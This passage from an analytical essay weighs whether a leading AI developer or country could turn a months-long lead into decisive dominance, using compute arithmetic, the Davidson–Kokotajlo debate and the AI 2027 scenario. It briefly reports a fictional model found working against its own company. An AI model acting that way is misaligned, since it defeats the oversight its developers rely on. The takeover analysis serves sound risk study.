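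A could also buy a smaller developer. If A, with 120,000 chips, bought one with 40,000, its compute would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 times B's, a bigger increase than it got from winning extra chips in the 12-month case above. A would also get any contracts the smaller developer had for future chips. But many developers rent their chips, and the leases might not transfer with the company. Competition authorities might also block the sale.

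Finally, more efficient software lets A run more AI researchers on the chips it has. But B may be able to copy A's software, unlike its chips.

### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought considers what would happen if AI also improved and built the chips. It describes three feedback loops, shown here in the order it expects them to start. Each probability is the chance that the loop would speed up by itself once AI has fully automated the work.

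| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | Training a new model (about 3 months) | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip design | Does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Adapting factories and making enough new chips (many months) | About 65% | About 6 |
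| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Building factories (years) | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent if the software and chip design loops run together, and at about 90 percent if all three loops do. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

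The slow loops are more likely to accelerate because they have better returns. Historically, each time all the resources in hardware research doubled, the computation a dollar could buy doubled about five times. AI would increase only the labour, so its returns would be lower, but Forethought thinks they would probably still be high enough for progress to accelerate. For production, the argument is that twice as many robots could build new robots twice as fast. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became much harder to get.

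The delays could also shrink as AI improves. New chip designs can already go into production within weeks, and most of the wait is for enough of the new chips to be made to matter. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion improves technology so much that chip design and production start at a fast pace as soon as software progress begins to slow. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for chips. If A and B both stalled there, B would catch up in software within weeks, and they would then compete to get more chips.

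Forethought expects the software loop to concentrate power because a developer can run it with the chips and algorithms it already has. The developer with the most chips and the best algorithms would progress fastest, and that might be one American company.

The chip design loop would give suppliers some of the power. A would still need TSMC to make its chips, SK hynix or a competitor to supply the memory, and the Dutch company ASML to build the machines that print the circuits. Each could raise its prices or sell to B as well. The chip production loop would spread power further, to countries that can quickly build mines, factories and power stations. Forethought names China and the Gulf states as likely participants.

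Suppose A's AI designs a chip twice as fast as any that B can buy, and each developer doubles its number of chips over the next year. A starts with 120,000 chips and adds 120,000 fast ones, which are equivalent to 240,000 old ones. B starts with 100,000 and adds 100,000 old ones. A's compute rises from 1.2 to 1.8 times B's. If the design is Nvidia's instead, both can buy the chip, and the ratio stays at 1.2. Google already uses its own chips, and The Information reports that OpenAI is in talks to install chips of its own, called Jalapeño, in a data centre. A could plausibly keep a good design to itself, but producing the chips would take a year and the help of companies that also supply B.

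Governments would also affect how widely the chip loops spread power. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and Japan dominates the supply of other critical components, but Second Thoughts observes that these countries have so far let the United States decide where the supply goes. If that continues, the American government may have more influence over who gets chips than any supplier does. That would help A if B were Chinese, but probably not if B were another American company.

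## When a capability gap becomes decisive

In the runaway example, A's software was 49 times as efficient as B's after 15 months. A could then run far more AI researchers than B, or much better ones, but it wouldn't yet control anything new. To dominate everyone else, A would have to turn its better AI into weapons, wealth or control over other people's systems. B would be only 1.3 months behind, so A would have to act quickly.

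### The length of a lead and the time to use it

If A is six months ahead, any plan that depends on only A having its present system must work within six months. The table compares three leads with two plans: a crippling attack on computer networks, which A needs three weeks to prepare, and a new weapon, which A needs 18 months to build and deploy.

| A's lead | Progress in that time, at ten times today's pace | Three-week plan | 18-month plan |
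|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months' worth | Ready about nine days before B catches up | 17 months too late |
| Six months | 5 years' worth | Ready over five months before | A year too late |
| Two years | 20 years' worth | Ready over 23 months before | Ready six months before |

The three weeks and 18 months are only examples, and better AI might shorten both. But B may also be able to protect itself before its AI catches up with A's. Suppose B can block the network attack with AI as good as A's was a month before A could launch it. A then has five months to attack if its lead is six months, but no time if its lead is one month.

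After a year of automated research, a 20 percent compute advantage puts A about a month ahead, and A would need almost six years to get six months ahead. A longer lead would have to come mostly from a head start or a much larger compute advantage.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The slowest route to dominance is economic. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything. That country would then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

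Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. An economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same steady rate. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

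He illustrates the idea with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time in years, and c is a constant that is the same for every country:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − c Y₀ t)

Suppose one economy starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent, and c is set so that the larger one's output would become infinite after 20 years. The larger economy is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at the start, twice its size after 10 years and six times its size after 18. Its share of world output passes 99 percent about five weeks before the 20 years end. As with software when r is above 1, most of the gap opens near the end.

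Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the others could form a bloc with 75 percent and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its trading partners. Davidson thinks the United States could exceed half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

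No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing, since a country might accept a few weeks or months of slower growth to gain lasting dominance. If a sudden break reduced everyone's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. It could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that let it keep growing faster.

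He takes diffusion more seriously. A country can take apart a robot it has bought, or train its own models on the outputs of an AI it rents. More importantly, the leader's AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. American companies would compete fiercely to sell that service, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

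Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a time. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

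A bloc that did this would set a precedent that some of its own members could use against the rest. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

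Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. On Earth, a leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. But if the leader had claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, matching its technology wouldn't help the others much. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent of those resources.

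### Whether a company could do it

Davidson also considers companies such as A. A would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then need more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined before the monopoly ended.

The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If A starts with $1 trillion, which Davidson considers generous, and uses its machines to build more machines, its capital has to double about 8.6 times to match that. Davidson's example is a nine-month monopoly, in which A's capital would have to double every month. The next table repeats this calculation for other leads, assuming that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow.

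| Length of monopoly | A's capital at the end if it doubles every year | Doubling time A would need to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $1.06 trillion | 3.5 days |
| Six months | $1.4 trillion | 3 weeks |
| Two years | $4 trillion | 12 weeks |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI matched people at most work. At that rate, even a two-year monopoly would leave A with 1 percent of what the rest of the world had. He therefore first thought a company was unlikely to succeed, though he found the idea surprisingly plausible.

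Davidson later revised this upwards, because by the end of a software intelligence explosion A would have much better AI with which to design its robots. Growth could also speed up along the way. One commenter pointed out that if the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough for the nine-month case. Davidson still thought A would probably fall short. In one of the cases he considered more plausible, A had a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that doubled every month. If the doubling time stayed at one month, A would end with $16 trillion, or 4 percent of what it needed.

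### Is a head start of months enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how much effort the leader would need. In a public exchange, he argued that a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He repeated his older argument that leaks and spying happen at human speed. By his reasoning, even if China's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, Americans would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a Chinese product and learn to make it.

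Davidson asked why AI wouldn't speed up copying as much as invention, since it could help with both and a copier starts with more clues than the inventor had. Kokotajlo replied that the two sides wouldn't have equally good AI. German engineers without advanced AI would take months or years to copy a product, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. If they used Chinese AI six months behind the leader's, they would work faster, but still far more slowly than the leader.

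Kokotajlo estimated the difference using the speeds in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of AI automating its own research. When the leader's software in that account is improving 100 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that such a gap would be enormous, and guessed that it might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying could then be too slow.

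His main reply was that software progress has to run out eventually, and that six months later the follower would have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories would take years more, the follower would have time to catch up in those as well.

Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap. He thought that by the time a follower had matched the leader's AI, the leader might have more than half the world's useful capital. Davidson agreed that this would be enough, but he doubted that physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software explosion. He thought such fast growth was more likely if the explosion came late enough for ordinary robotics to improve first.

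Kokotajlo first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly with that much compute, then continued by simply assuming that they would need six more months. Even someone who thinks months can be decisive therefore considers a head start worth much less against a rival with far more chips, and this weakness matters for A and B.

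Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about whether other companies could hold out for a share of the gains. ASML might refuse to work with the leader on poor terms, since it could wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines. Davidson replied that replacing ASML would take many months, even with much better AI. But he agreed that waiting would not work if the leader could sabotage every follower for years, and said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

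### Faster routes

A could also become dominant without owning half the world's factories. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest military lead could become decisive, and give cyberspace as an example. A cyberattack needs little new equipment, so a lead of weeks could be enough to carry one out.

Software defences can also improve as quickly as AI does. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace in cyberspace, and that better AI could even make the world more stable in areas that favour the defender. A's lead would be decisive in cyberspace only if A could find weaknesses faster than others could repair them. B and the world's other defenders might be able to repair them fast enough with weaker AI, particularly if they could use A's public models.

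Military research offers larger gains but takes longer. Kokotajlo suggested that over the past century, a 20-year lead in military technology would arguably have let a country the size of Israel defeat one the size of the United States, and he proposed 40 years for anyone who thought 20 was too few. At 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress, so he expected it to be decisive.

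This comparison treats 50 years of research as if it were 50 years of finished weapons. An army from 50 years in the future would arrive with its aircraft built, its spare parts in storage and its crews trained, while A would have the designs but still have to make everything. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why even AI far better than people might not speed up technology very much, including slow scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation.

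Kokotajlo thought very good AI might get around these delays by working out the theory first, running only the experiments it needed, and dividing them among thousands of laboratories that the leader had hired. He put the chance between 5 and 50 percent that a leader could, this way, take under three months to go from automated research to microscopic machines that build things atom by atom. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. Nobody has built such machines, so neither man had much evidence.

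### What a leader's months are worth in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By August 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10 percent. DeepCent is two months behind, even though it has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models. OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 25 times as fast as they would without AI, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast.

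In June, OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at 10 times the ordinary rate, so the two-month lag is consistent with the difference in speed. Over those two months, OpenBrain would have made roughly two to four years of ordinary progress. By September it reaches 50 times the ordinary rate, about a year of progress every week, so a two-month lead would soon amount to most of a decade of progress.

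American officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. The question is still unresolved by September, and OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent is only two months. Chinese leaders nevertheless conclude that small differences in AI today mean critical gaps in military capability later.

The lead also gives OpenBrain time to be careful, but the company finds it hard to use that time. Its safety researchers find signs that its newest model is working against the company, and they want to stop using the model until they understand why. Others reply that DeepCent is just two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. The chief executive proposes more training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

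The story illustrates what people might do with a lead, but it isn't evidence that leads will be worth this much. Its authors based the speeds on their own forecasts, and they say they are substantially uncertain about the pace. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when AI will code better than any person.

### A company's lead and a country's lead

In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are further behind than China is. In July they release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They ask the government for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the president's support.

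If A and B are both American, A's lead doesn't let it defy the US government, which can regulate or tax A, take its chips, or put officials in charge of it. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up plans to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. After a leak about the misbehaving model, the government joins a committee that oversees the company, and considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

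If a government merges two domestic developers, the lead of one over the other disappears, but their lead over a foreign developer grows. Suppose A has 120,000 chips, B has 100,000, and C, a developer in another country, has 50,000. Before the merger, A has 20 percent more compute than B and 2.4 times as much as C. The merged project has 4.4 times as much as C. At λ = 0.5, its research runs 2.1 times as fast as C's, compared with 1.5 times for A alone.

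A could also win by merging with B. Kokotajlo thought a company with a lead of a few months might persuade its government to combine everyone's compute to beat China, with the leading company's managers and AI systems quietly in charge. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger in safety rules, which, if badly designed, could let a government slow down every developer except a favourite. They also warn that people with privileged access to the best AI could use it to influence key decision-makers.

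In Davidson's analysis, a company has some advantages over a country. It is usually better at coordinating its own actions, so it can refuse sales that would help its rivals, whereas a country's companies compete to make them. But a company that tried to outgrow the world would be building an industrial base it could use to make weapons. That would give its government strong reasons to step in, and the company would have to prevent this the whole time it was trying to outgrow the world.

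### Deterrence, pre-emption and agreement

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that nuclear weapons protect countries with much weaker economies. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because each could threaten enormous damage in return. He argued that growth alone wouldn't change this as long as a country could still retaliate after being attacked.

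Davidson admitted that his essay should have addressed this objection. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably find a way at some stage to prevent retaliation. He called this more speculative. The objection is serious for a leader that has only months, because it would have to find and disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces, and be confident enough in untested methods to risk its own cities.

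Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to threaten or take action before the leader is ready. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the president's advisers ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

The speed of the leader's plan affects how rivals behave. If A needs 18 months to build a weapon, rivals may notice and have time to negotiate. If it needs three weeks to prepare a cyberattack, they may have to act before they know whether A has a lead. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the mere belief that a rival is months from a breakthrough could be destabilising. He adds that governments would be acting on rumours, because outsiders can't easily see the work inside commercial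 data centres.

The country that is behind has a reason to want an agreement. In *AI 2027*, China seeks one, but the Americans prefer to extend their lead. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments negotiate limits on destabilising uses of AI, fund ways to verify compliance, and practise for a crisis with war games. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal from July for a deal among all the major powers, under which the United States and China would slow down together and each could verify what the other was doing. Development that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade.

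If everyone slows down, the same calendar lead matters much less. A one-month lead is a twelfth of a one-year transition but less than a hundredth of a ten-year one. But A would still have more compute than B, and its lead would grow over the longer period, so an agreement to slow down might also have to limit compute or require developers to share what they learn.

### Whether leads last long enough to plan around

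Abiri argues mainly against the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, and that the record suggests it won't. He uses figures from Stanford's AI Index to compare the best American model with the best Chinese one.

| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena score | 9.3 percent (January 2024) | 1.7 percent (February 2025) |
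| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a test of mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The gaps shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. He also thinks export controls have worked poorly, partly because they pushed Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips.

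These figures probably overstate how far China caught up, because a test can't show much of a gap when both countries' models get nearly everything right. Later estimates still put Chinese models four to eight months behind. But that lag supports Abiri's more modest claim that leads last for months, not decades.

Abiri concedes that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits, but he doubts it would. He thinks a racing country would take on permanent risks for a temporary advantage, because its rivals would have the same dangerous AI a few months later.

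Kokotajlo's argument about human-speed copying is the obvious reply to Abiri's evidence, which comes from years when people did the research in both countries. Leaks and job changes could keep up with human researchers, but they might not keep up if AI did the leader's research.

Abiri considers the claim that self-improving AI gives the first mover a growing advantage. He responds that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But neither kind of weapon speeds up research into its successor, so we can't infer much from these examples about a developer whose AI does.

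Abiri and Kokotajlo could both accept that the leader will be only months ahead, but they disagree about what it could do in that time. Davidson's calculations suggest that, for anything involving factories, this depends on whether machines take weeks or a year to copy themselves.
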